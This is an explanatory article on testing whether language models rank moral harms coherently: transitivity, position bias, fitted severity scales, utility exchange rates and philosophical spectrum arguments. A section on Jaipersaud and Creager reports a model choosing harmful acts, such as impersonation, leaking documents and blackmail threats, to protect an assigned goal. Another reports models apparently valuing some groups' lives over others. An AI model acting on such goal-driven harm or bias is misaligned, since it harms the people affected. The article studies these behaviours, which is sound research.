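| Theft worse than lie | Lie worse than fracture | Theft worse than fracture | One ranking, at least half the time | One ranking, at least 90% | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | pass | fail | fail | fail |
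| 60% | 60% | 40% | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | pass | pass | fail | fail |

In the top row, the ranking theft, lie, fracture agrees with the verdicts on each pair at least half the time. But no mixture of rankings can produce these numbers, because $1 + 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$, which is above the limit of 1. If every ranking the model draws puts the theft above the lie and the lie above the fracture, every one also puts the theft above the fracture, so the rate for theft over fracture would have to be 100%. A rate of 51% would make a cleaner example, because 50% counts as a tie, which weak stochastic transitivity as defined above doesn't allow there.

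The 60–60–40 row is the reverse case, with the same percentages as the earlier table of four rankings. Its majorities form a cycle, but $0.6 + 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.8$, so a mixture of rankings could produce these percentages.

These standards are hard to meet by chance when there are many options. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) reports that, for five options, 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5% fit a mixture.

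Models often fail the strong form. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. They tested every pair among 50 people, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders, and measured how far each $P_{xz}$ fell short of the strong standard. The shortfalls were larger than random variation around a single ranking could explain, even when the researchers held wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

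The models also failed the strong standard when they compared city populations and isotope half-lives. Those questions have correct answers that form a ranking, so failing it doesn't show that a model's values are unusual. Chawla and colleagues attribute the failures to several rankings inside one model.

### Seven moral violations, five models

Wasson and colleagues used three of the standards, leaving out the strong one. They took one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing from a published collection. Each describes a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They sorted the descriptions into six blocks by how wrong people had rated them, with one violation of each principle per block. The most severe block includes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and an American ambassador joking in Britain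 about how stupid Americans are (loyalty).

Each of the six blocks contained seven acts, which make 21 pairs. The researchers asked five models which act in each pair was morally worse, then swapped the two acts and asked again. This gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities, one for each combination of block, order and model. To test whether a mixture of rankings could produce a set, they had a program search for weights on all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven acts that would reproduce its 21 probabilities.

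The first three columns of figures show how many of each model's 12 sets met each standard. The last two use the rankings in the paper's appendix, for the blocks where a model had a ranking in both orders. They show how many of the 21 pairs the two rankings disagreed on.

| Model | One ranking | One ranking at 90% | Mixture | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
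| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 18 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 17 and 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 14 of 30 | |

The majority verdicts formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than the one set in 400 expected from random verdicts. But only eight sets met the 90% standard, six of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's majority verdicts formed a ranking in nine sets, none of which met the standard.

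The models were probably more orderly than the count of 13 sets fitting a mixture suggests, because the mixture test is very strict when probabilities are close to 100%. In the last row of the earlier table, a model that follows one ranking at least 97% of the time still fails, because $0.99 + 0.99 - 0.97 = 1.01$. GPT-5.2 met the 90% standard on the fourth block in reversed order but failed the mixture test on the same probabilities. Cases that miss this narrowly would pass with a small tolerance, but Wasson and colleagues don't state how large a discrepancy they allowed.

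### Rankings that come from position

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the list of cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. This count includes changes of any size, from a swap of two neighbouring acts to a complete reversal. GPT-5.2's rankings barely changed between orders, and DeepSeek's changed only a little. For the other three models, whenever both orders produced a ranking, the two rankings were nearly opposite.

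When swapping two acts reverses the majority verdict, the model picked the same position both times. Llama 4 did this on 20 of the 21 pairs in the fifth block, yet both orders count among the 36 successes. Ten of the 36 come from blocks like this one.

Position bias can produce cycles or a perfect ranking, depending on how the tester orders the acts in each pair. Suppose a model always picks the first act. If the tester makes the pairs from a fixed list and always puts the act that is higher on the list first, the model will rank the acts in list order without any cycles, and swapping the order within every pair will reverse the ranking. If the tester instead randomizes which act comes first in each pair, the model will produce cycles at the rate expected from coin flips.

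A ranking can meet the 90% standard and still depend on presentation order. Grok met the standard only once, on the first block in reversed order, and the original order produced the opposite verdict on 20 of the 21 pairs. A tester should therefore check that a ranking holds when the order is reversed before counting it as a success.

Cycles can also persist when the order is swapped. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had one cycle, made up of the same three acts in both models and both orders. The acts were a staff member talking over a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her bulldog, and a former general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. Position bias can't easily explain a cycle this stable, although the majorities behind it may have been narrow.

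### What averaging does to a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before looking for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues did this by averaging the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, one for each combination of block and order. After averaging, the answers from four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture. All four models ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad, as most people do.

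They call this result an aggregation artifact, because the individual sets were much less orderly. In the clearest case, Gemini, none of the 12 sets fit a mixture, but their average did. If every set fits a mixture, their average must too. Averaging can also easily produce a fit from sets that don't fit, because conflicting probabilities average out near 50%, and any three probabilities between one-third and two-thirds satisfy the triangle inequality.

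For a single ranking, averaging can help or hurt:

| | Theft worse than lie | Lie worse than fracture | Theft worse than fracture | Majority ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 60% | 90% | theft, lie, fracture |
| Set 2 | 20% | 90% | 0% | lie, fracture, theft |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | none, because the verdicts form a cycle |

Averaging made Llama 4's verdicts less coherent. None of its individual sets of answers had more than five cycles, but its averaged answers had 11 among the 35 groups of three, slightly more than coin flips would produce. Its position bias probably cancelled out in the average, leaving little underlying preference.

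The paper also states that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones, which is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok but not of GPT-5.2. The averaged ranking for GPT-5.2, the most orderly model in the study, is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders, so it does describe some of the model's actual choices.

Wasson and colleagues averaged over both presentation orders and blocks. Averaging over orders is the usual way to remove position bias. But different blocks involve different acts, such as trapping cats in one and swerving to hit a squirrel in another, and a model may reasonably rank the principles differently in each. They don't report results for each block averaged over its two orders alone, which would be a fairer test of whether the models had rankings once position bias was removed.

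The study was also limited by its reliance on first-token probabilities. Models couldn't reason before answering, and Claude was excluded because it doesn't provide these probabilities. Reasoning may well help, since Tak and colleagues (2026), whose results Andrews summarises, found widespread violations of transitivity and related rules but far fewer in models that used extra reasoning tokens.

The severity ratings came from people, and the models may rate the same violations differently. Ratings within a block also differ by up to 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so some pairs were easy to judge. Neither problem affects whether a given set of verdicts contains a cycle, but both make it hard to tell whether a model that ranks physical care first gives that principle the most weight or was shown worse violations of it.

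### People and older models

People seem to do better than the models. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), Regenwetter and a different group of colleagues tested 28 people's moral judgments. Each person's choices were consistent with both a single ranking followed loosely and a mixture of rankings. But a single ranking fit poorly when few errors were allowed, so people, like most of the models, didn't apply one ranking firmly.

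The comparison is biased in people's favor. A person's choice probabilities must be estimated from a limited number of choices, and the statistical test rejects a standard only if chance can't explain the departure. The models' probabilities were exact, and their test made no allowance for chance. The human study also pooled answers across different descriptions, so its results are most comparable to the models' averaged results, in which four of the five models passed both standards.

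Research on choices outside morality has found similar results in people. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 datasets, many from studies that had reported intransitive choices. Only four differed significantly from what a mixture of rankings would produce, about as many as would be expected by chance. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) still describes human violations as rare and disputed.

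Older language models were also mostly consistent when choosing between gambles. Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles. Within each set, the chance of winning mostly rose a little at each step while the prize fell, so neighbouring gambles were close. They presented each set in six formats and checked the choices against both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture standard, making 600 tests in all. Only 11 tests found substantial evidence of a violation. All 11 involved chatbot versions, and six occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

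This record is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because the researchers pooled both presentation orders. A model that always picks the first option would appear to choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, which is the exact centre of the region that the mixture standard allows. The versions without chatbot training had no violations and consistently fit a mixture best, as such a model would. The study doesn't show whether, or how much, these versions responded to the gambles.

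*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) avoids this problem by using menus instead of pairs. Choosing an option from a menu reveals that the chooser likes it at least as much as the others. The generalized axiom of revealed preference extends the ban on cycles to such choices. If a chain of choices reveals that option A is at least as good as option B, no choice may reveal that B is strictly better than A.

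Each of 39 models rated its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, including that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many. The model then went through 160 menus, each with 100 packages of answers to all five statements, and picked the package from each menu that best fit its preferences. Moving closer to the preferred answer on one statement meant moving further from it on another. Several models picked the first option every time. Because Seror filled the menus at random, this amounted to choosing at random and couldn't be mistaken for a stable preference.

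Seror scored each model's consistency and compared it with the scores of 1,000 simulated sets of random choices. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of the simulations, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. The seven still scored low, one of them only 0.333 on a scale where 1 means no contradictions. The menus may partly explain the low scores, since 100 packages might not include the one a consistent model would otherwise choose.

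The seven models also included the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, which strongly disagreed with all five statements when it could answer freely but chose packages that implied views near the middle of the scale. So the test shows that some 2024 models were more consistent than chance, which is much weaker than showing that they had stable moral views.

### Cycles in automated judges

Developers often have one language model judge the output of others, and these judgments can also form cycles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents on four criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Across all documents, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed cycles, depending on the model and the criterion, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

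Much of that contrast arises because eight summaries make 56 groups of three, which gives each document 56 chances to contain a cycle. If 0.8% of groups formed cycles independently, about 36% of documents would have at least one, and the judge with that rate had cycles in 33%. At a rate of 4.1%, independent cycles would affect about 90% of documents, but the judge with that rate had cycles in only 50% because they were concentrated in fewer documents. In its worst document, 17 of the 56 groups formed cycles. Random verdicts would produce 14 on average, and the maximum possible is 20.

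Cycles were often most widespread for fluency, probably because nearly all the summaries were fluent and the judges had trouble ranking them. This supports testing harms of similar severity separately. Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but the repaired rankings didn't consistently agree better with human rankings.

Other judges have higher rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compares long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable groups, 12.2% of Llama 4's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. Gemini 2.5's rate is more than half the coin-flip rate.

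When verdicts contain cycles, testers who save money by comparing every item with one fixed reference can get a ranking that depends on the reference they chose. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found this problem in rankings of AI models, and found that comparing every pair gave more reliable results. A tester who ranks harms by comparing each one with the theft could likewise get a different ranking by comparing each one with the lie.

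## Fitting one severity scale and checking it against new choices

A ranking orders harms but doesn't show how firmly a language model separates them, and it can't represent verdicts that vary from run to run. A fitted severity scale gives each harm one score and uses the gap between two scores to calculate the probability that the model chooses one harm over the other. Software can fit a scale to almost any set of verdicts, even one full of cycles, so the useful test is whether the scale predicts choices that the tester left out of the fit.

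### Fitting three harms by hand

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of judging harm $x$ worse than harm $y$ is

$$P_{xy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_x-s_y)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{P_{xy}}{1-P_{xy}} = s_x - s_y,$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the severity scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose a language model judges the theft worse than the lie in 70 of 100 runs, the lie worse than the short fracture in 80, and the theft worse than the short fracture in 80. The log-odds are 0.847, 1.386 and 1.386. No scores can match all three, because the gap between the theft and the fracture would have to be the sum of the other two gaps, 2.233.

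A simple compromise is to add up each harm's log-odds against the others and divide by the number of harms:

- theft: $(0.847 + 1.386)/3 = 0.744$
- lie: $(-0.847 + 1.386)/3 = 0.180$
- short fracture: $(-1.386 - 1.386)/3 = -0.924$

| Verdict | Observed | Gap between scores | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| theft worse than lie | 70% | 0.564 | 64% |
| lie worse than short fracture | 80% | 1.104 | 75% |
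| theft worse than short fracture | 80% | 1.668 | 84% |

Software usually picks the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Here those scores predict 65%, 75% and 85%, and they reproduce each harm's total. For example, the theft was judged worse in 150 of its 200 comparisons, and the fitted scores also predict 65 + 85 = 150. If one harm is judged worse in every comparison, no finite score is high enough, so the software needs a penalty on extreme scores.

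The Thurstone model is a common alternative. It treats the severity of each harm as varying from one judgment to the next along a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so that

$$P_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. With equal variances, its predictions are nearly the same as Bradley–Terry's. With a separate variance for each harm, it can match the three observed rates exactly, for instance by giving the lie no variation at all. That perfect fit is no achievement. The model has three means and three variances, of which four numbers matter once we fix the zero point and the unit, and it has only three rates to match. It still can't fit a cycle, because the harm with the higher mean always wins the majority.

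In both models, a gap measures how reliably the language model picks one harm over another, which may differ from how much worse it considers that harm. If it picked 101 deaths over 100 every time and the theft over the lie 70% of the time, the first gap would be larger, even though one extra death in a hundred is a small proportional change. Gaps also depend on settings such as temperature. Halving the temperature squares the odds of a one-token choice, which doubles every Bradley–Terry gap.

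### Leaving some choices out

A scale that represents choices already made is easy to find. Any complete and transitive set of verdicts has one, and an analyst who may redescribe the options can find one for much stranger behaviour. For example, if a model always picks the first option, a scale that scores options only by their position fits every choice, but it does not measure harm.

A scale is more informative when it has few numbers and many verdicts to account for. Twenty harms have 190 choice probabilities but only 19 independent gaps, so a close fit is already some evidence. Prediction is better evidence, because the scores can't adapt to quirks in verdicts that the tester set aside. With 20 harms, a tester might fit the scale to 152 pairs and predict the other 38. The meaning of a success depends on what the tester sets aside:

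| Set aside | What a good prediction supports |
|---|---|
| some repeats of every question | the answers are stable |
| some pairs of harms | one scale links the verdicts |
| a whole wording or context | the scale holds beyond one way of asking |
| a different kind of question | the scores matter outside comparisons of harms |

A scale can still have high accuracy because many pairs are easy to predict. The earlier five-tier model chooses at random between harms in the same tier, so a good scale would predict all its choices on the 160 pairs from different tiers but only about half on the other 30, for an overall accuracy of 92%.

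### Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to fit one scale to a language model's preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and made them choose which implied state of the world they would prefer. They usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

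Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of the pairs. They fitted a Thurstone model to an initial set, added pairs whose outcomes had close fitted scores or had rarely appeared, and fitted the model again. They call the resulting scores utilities, and a higher utility means that an outcome is more preferred.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. The fitted utilities predicted held-out preferences more accurately in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

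These results are good evidence of a broad order, because arbitrary answers would have produced far more cycles and been impossible to predict. They provide little evidence about close pairs, since a set that ranges from a kayak to an asteroid contains many easy comparisons. The accuracy score also depends only on which option the model favours, so a predicted 55% counts as correct when the true rate is 95%.

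Mazeika and colleagues found that pooling the two orders made utilities fit held-out choices much better. Models sometimes picked "A" or "B" whatever the order, and the paper interprets this as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to choose. The better fit is offered as evidence, but it doesn't establish that interpretation, because pooling would also improve the fit if position bias were unrelated to indifference and cancelled out across the two orders.

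### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most disputed results are the exchange rates. For each group of people, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of saving different numbers of them and fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b,$$

where $N$ is the number of people. They then worked out how many people from one group had the same utility as a given number from another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

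The logarithm can turn a mild preference into an extreme exchange rate. If two groups have the same slope $a$ but different constants, the rate is $e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$. If $a$ is 0.2 and the constants differ by 0.46, the rate is ten to one. Yet if every outcome has a variance of 1, the model would save the favoured group only 63% of the time when the numbers are equal. It would save ten people rather than one from the same group just as often. The high rate therefore comes as much from a weak response to numbers as from favouritism. Doubling the slope would reduce it to about three to one.

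Critics also questioned how the models interpreted the choice. Models were asked which state of the world they would prefer, but weren't told that choosing one group meant losing the other. A model could therefore read each option as a piece of news. News that someone in the United States recovered from malaria implies that someone there had malaria, which is unusual and perhaps worrying. The same news from Nigeria implies much less beyond the recovery itself. A model could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more.

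One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with options that stated both who would be saved and who would die. The rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and the rate between Christian and atheist lives from 5.9 to 1.4, but the order of the groups stayed the same.

The paper's first author replied that the team had meant to compare the states of the world that the news implied. Stating the trade-off describes different states, he said, so it could reasonably change the utilities. He agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and added that the rates move much closer to one when the models reason first. His reply defends the measurements but weakens their most alarming interpretation, because if the scores include everything the news implies, they don't measure how much the models value the lives alone.

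Later work has also found unequal rates. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a forum post summarising an experiment by the blogger Arctotherium, reports that only one of the models tested was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. The experiment used a similar method, so the same doubts about what the rates mean apply.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes, either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings of outcomes about human life were less stable, with an average correlation of 0.88.

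They also divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that spread is probably noise, since the largest of five imperfect estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. The ratio is not a number of lives, and because they set the utility of no change at zero, it swings widely when the second outcome is almost as good as no change. The context could also change the question, because a model may pick whatever suits a Reddit post. Still, anyone quoting an exchange rate should state the prompt that produced it.

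### Does the scale predict choices between a harm and a goal?

A severity scale is more convincing if its scores also predict answers to another kind of question. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They wrote descriptions of 22 harms, ranging from making someone wait ten minutes to causing 100 deaths and including leaking confidential documents and threatening to reveal an affair. The model judged which of two harms was more severe, and the researchers averaged its token probabilities over five wordings and both orders of each pair.

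A Bradley–Terry scale matched the model's preferred direction on 98% of the 231 harm pairs, leaving about five mismatches, all in close comparisons. This figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers fitted the scale to these same pairs and deliberately included mild, moderate and severe harms.

The stronger test used 252 conflicts between a goal and a harm. In one, the model could prevent a hospital from closing permanently only by impersonating an executive. The researchers had scored the importance of 14 goals in the same way as the severity of the harms, from separate comparisons that never set a goal against a harm. They then predicted the log-odds of choosing the harmful act from

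$$\alpha + \beta_G \times \text{goal importance} - \beta_H \times \text{harm severity}.$$

This equation explained 56% of the variation across conflicts left out of the fit, compared with 30% for severity alone and 23% for goal importance alone. It did just as well when the researchers left out every conflict involving a particular harm, so the severity score was useful even for harms whose conflicts weren't used to fit the equation.

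An equation fitted directly to the conflicts, with a separate effect for each goal and harm, explained 81%. So each harm seems to deter the model by a fairly steady amount whatever the goal, but its severity score captures only part of that amount. Adding an effect for each category of harm, such as deception or coercion, raised the share explained only from 56% to 59%, so the missing part is mostly specific to individual goals and harms.

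The model's tool call almost always matched the one-token choice earlier in the same conversation. The model made the harmful call about 98% of the time when the researchers had inserted the harmful answer into the transcript, and about 3% of the time when they had inserted the refusal. This shows that the model follows an answer already in its transcript, which is a weaker finding than showing that the severity scale predicts a fresh decision.

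Placing 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios was a harder test. The conflicts partly kept their order from least to most likely to produce a harmful choice, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the probabilities changed greatly. On the fitted line, a conflict with a 99% chance of a harmful choice in the short prompt had only an 8% chance in a scenario. The model also chose harm more often when it had to make a tool call (74%) than when it described its next action in a sentence (48%).

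In simulated mailboxes, the rate of harmful acts fell from 45% when the prompt spelled out the harmful option to 3% when the model had to find the facts itself. That drop is weak evidence about severity, because 84% of runs in the hardest version ended in neither the harmful act nor a refusal. So the scale roughly indicates which conflicts are riskier, but it can't give the probability of harm in a new setting.

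Studies that rank values such as honesty and care, instead of harms, have also had mixed results. Chiu et al. (2026) report in *LitmusValues* that value priorities inferred from choices in dilemmas predict risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate safety test. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* found that value rankings predicted a model's behaviour on new questions only some of the time.

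### Do the sizes of the differences fit together?

A model can rank harms consistently but give inconsistent estimates of how far apart they are. Suppose it puts fair compensation at $3,000 for the theft and $5,000 for the lie, but when asked how much more the victim of the lie should get, it answers $800. Both methods rank the lie as worse, but the $2,000 difference from the first is two and a half times as large as the $800 from the second.

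Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for this kind of mismatch in judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also showed the models two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the offers equally good. If the answers come from one set of dollar values, the two methods must agree on average. They asked each question 15 times to allow for noise.

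The two methods gave significantly different sizes in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%. The second range probably understates the reversals, because the researchers counted one only when both methods showed a statistically clear preference, but the methods still disagreed far more often about size than about order.

The best-fitting set of dollar values differed from the average answers by 2% to 6% of typical prices for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel figures come from just three rooms, and Ford and colleagues warn against comparing the domains directly because the questions were structured differently. They also didn't test people, who may be just as inconsistent. Harms could be harder to price than hotel rooms, since no amount of money may seem enough for some of them.

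Mazeika and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in more capable models, although a scale that measures only order gives no reason for them to match. A tester could do the same with harms by asking whether an even chance of the lasting fracture or the theft is worse than the lie for certain. The test is weak when the two results have similar scores, because almost any sensible score for the gamble will fall between them and so be close to their average.

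*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether larger gaps in fitted utility would lead models to produce better work. Larger gaps had no such effect, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better output than a contest with nothing at stake. This is only indirect evidence about how models judge severity, because a model could judge one outcome far worse than another and still be unable to write any better to prevent it, or not believe that its writing would make a difference.

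### Why a scale can fit when ladders fail

Mazeika and colleagues reported good fits, while Ajayi and colleagues found many reversals on ladders built from the same outcomes. The two tests differ in how close the items are, and one simple model of the errors could produce both results.

Suppose a language model has a real severity scale, but each question also shifts its log-odds by a fixed quirk that depends on the exact wording. Suppose too that the quirks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the tester compares each of two harms with the theft, and the harms' scores are 3 apart, the quirks will almost never reverse their order. If the harms are neighbouring rungs 0.3 apart, the quirks will reverse them about a third of the time. A seven-rung ladder has six such steps, so most ladders would fail. Asking the same question 20 times wouldn't help, because the quirk would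 be the same each time.

Averaging over ten wordings with independent effects cuts the chance of reversing the neighbouring harms on the scale from about 34% to 9%. Jaipersaud and Creager averaged over ten prompts for each pair, while Ajayi and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied only the order of the options. Averaging can also bring a model's scale closer to people's. *UtilityBench* (2026) compared how language models and 25 people ranked 1,500 errors by how serious their consequences would be. The correlation was 0.71, and it rose as the researchers pooled more judgments from either the models or the people.

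The measures also differ in how sensitive they are to harms being out of order. If every harm in a ranking of 50 swaps places with a neighbour (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the new ranking has a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, although 25 neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. At the correlation of 0.96 that Trhlik and colleagues found, harms could typically move about four places. A ladder test that requires every step to be in order would fail if a single pair were swapped.

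A scale averaged over many prompts may not match the model's verdict on the single prompt a user sends. Averaging can also create an order that the individual sets of verdicts lack, as in Wasson and colleagues' aggregation artifact, or blend several scales that the model uses in different contexts. A tester can check for these problems by fitting the scale to some wordings and contexts and predicting the verdicts in others, with separate scores for pairs of harms close in severity.

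## When a careful judge of harms may break the rules

A coherence score counts every broken rule as a mistake. Some philosophers argue that a reasonable judge may break transitivity or completeness, so a tester who ignores their arguments may mark a defensible view as a fault.

### From a short agony to a long ache

Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, describes nine headaches. The first is an excruciating migraine that lasts five minutes. Each of the others is somewhat milder than the one before and lasts at least twice as long: 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes, then 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. The day-long headache is only slightly worse than being unconscious.

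Rachels argues that each headache is worse than the one before, because doubling the duration outweighs a modest drop in intensity. Yet he thinks the day-long headache is no worse than the five minutes of agony, and most of the migraine sufferers he asked preferred the day-long headache. If he is right on both points, "worse than" is not transitive, because eight steps, each to a worse headache, lead to one that is no worse than the first. To rule out other reasons for preferring one headache, he stipulates that the person spends the rest of the day unconscious and that dread plays no part.

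No single severity scale can fit all these verdicts. Suppose a headache's badness is its badness per minute multiplied by its length. A day is 288 times as long as five minutes, so a day of mild pain is no worse than five minutes of agony only if a minute of the agony is at least 288 times as bad as a minute of the mild pain. Over eight steps, the badness per minute would have to fall by slightly more than half each time, on average. At least one headache would then be no worse than the one before it.

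A defender of transitivity can therefore object that some of the steps are too big. Smaller steps require a longer series, but the durations soon become hard to imagine. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) discusses a version in which a year of agony becomes, after 25 doublings in duration, a mild pain lasting more than 33 million years.

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, reaches the same conflict with two questions. The first is whether it is better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. The second is whether it is better to live a very long life with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, or the same life with 16 bites a month and no torture. Temkin has asked thousands of people, and he estimates that over 95% choose the shorter pain in the first question and the extra bite in the second.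 But applying the first answer repeatedly, to ever milder and longer pains, leads from the torture to the extra bite, so by transitivity the torture would have to be the better option.

Temkin suggests that different considerations matter in different comparisons. People roughly multiply intensity by duration when they compare two similar pains, but they ask which harm would seriously damage a life when they compare torture with a mosquito bite. If a harm's badness depends on what it is compared with, the verdicts may not form a ranking. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now argues only that transitivity conflicts with the two popular answers, and doesn't say which of the three to give up.

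### Replies to the spectrum

The longer series depend on intuitions about very large numbers, and Broome (2004), in *Weighing Lives*, thinks nobody has reason to trust such intuitions. Rachels considers a similar objection to a second series of his own, which starts with one year of agony and ends with $10^{50}$ years of mild pain. If a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and the badness of pain adds up, then about $10^{13}$ years of mild pain are worse than a year of agony, because a year contains about 10.5 million three-second periods. (Rachels gives $10^{16}$ because he counts a thousand times too many periods, but both figures are far below $10^{50}$.) Rachels rejects the claim about three seconds, although he finds it too hard to settle by intuition, and he considers the nine headaches the better example.

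In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Pummer (2013) defends the intuition that two years of torture are worse than any number of years of mild pain from a hangnail. He extrapolates from numbers people can imagine. The torture seems worse than 4 years of the mild pain, and just as clearly worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years. If some enormous number of years would reverse this judgment, people's confidence in it should fall as the number grows, but for many people it doesn't. This is suggestive, but the judgment might reverse only after billions of years, and a slight loss of confidence between 4 and 128 years would be hard to notice.

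The argument also needs a series that gets from agony to a mild ache. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* reports an objection by Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve that the general form of the argument is invalid, because small reductions don't have to add up to a large one. If a pain of 100 falls by 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, it never drops below 80. A fixed number of noticeable steps, as in the nine headaches, avoids this problem.

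Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity*, offers a psychological explanation for these verdicts. When two options are similar in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide on another. They compare neighbouring headaches by duration because the pain is about equally intense, but they compare the first and last by intensity because it differs enormously. Voorhoeve concludes that the verdicts may reflect bias and are not sufficient grounds for allowing cycles.

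Nebel argues that people who accept the cycle must also accept a stranger claim, that a bad life can be better than one that isn't bad. He imagines a life with one year of agony and enough ecstasy, say three years, to make it neither good nor bad overall. He then imagines a series of lives with the same ecstasy but progressively milder and longer pain. Each life seems worse than the one before, and before long one of them is clearly bad. Anything worse than a bad life is also bad, so all the later lives are bad, including the last, whose only pain is mild. But if the year of agony is worse than the mild pain, the first life is worse than the last, even though only the last is bad.

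Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, shows that the judgments about pain cause trouble even without transitivity:

1. Some longer period of torture is worse than two years of torture.
2. If a pain is worse than two years of torture, a slightly milder pain is also worse than two years of torture, provided it lasts long enough.
3. Applying the second claim again and again, all the way down to a hangnail, some number of years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture.

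Every comparison here is with the same two years of torture, so the argument does not rely on transitivity. Someone who thinks that extra duration can outweigh a slight drop in intensity between neighbouring pains has little reason to reject the second claim. Pummer concludes that spectrum arguments are at most weak evidence against transitivity. His argument and Nebel's strengthen the case for transitivity, but a judge who accepts Rachels's verdicts still holds a considered position.

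### No verdict is different from a tie

A judge may also find that neither of two harms is worse. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) uses this idea against the spectrum arguments, suggesting that a rational person may regard some of the options as incommensurate, with no ranking between them.

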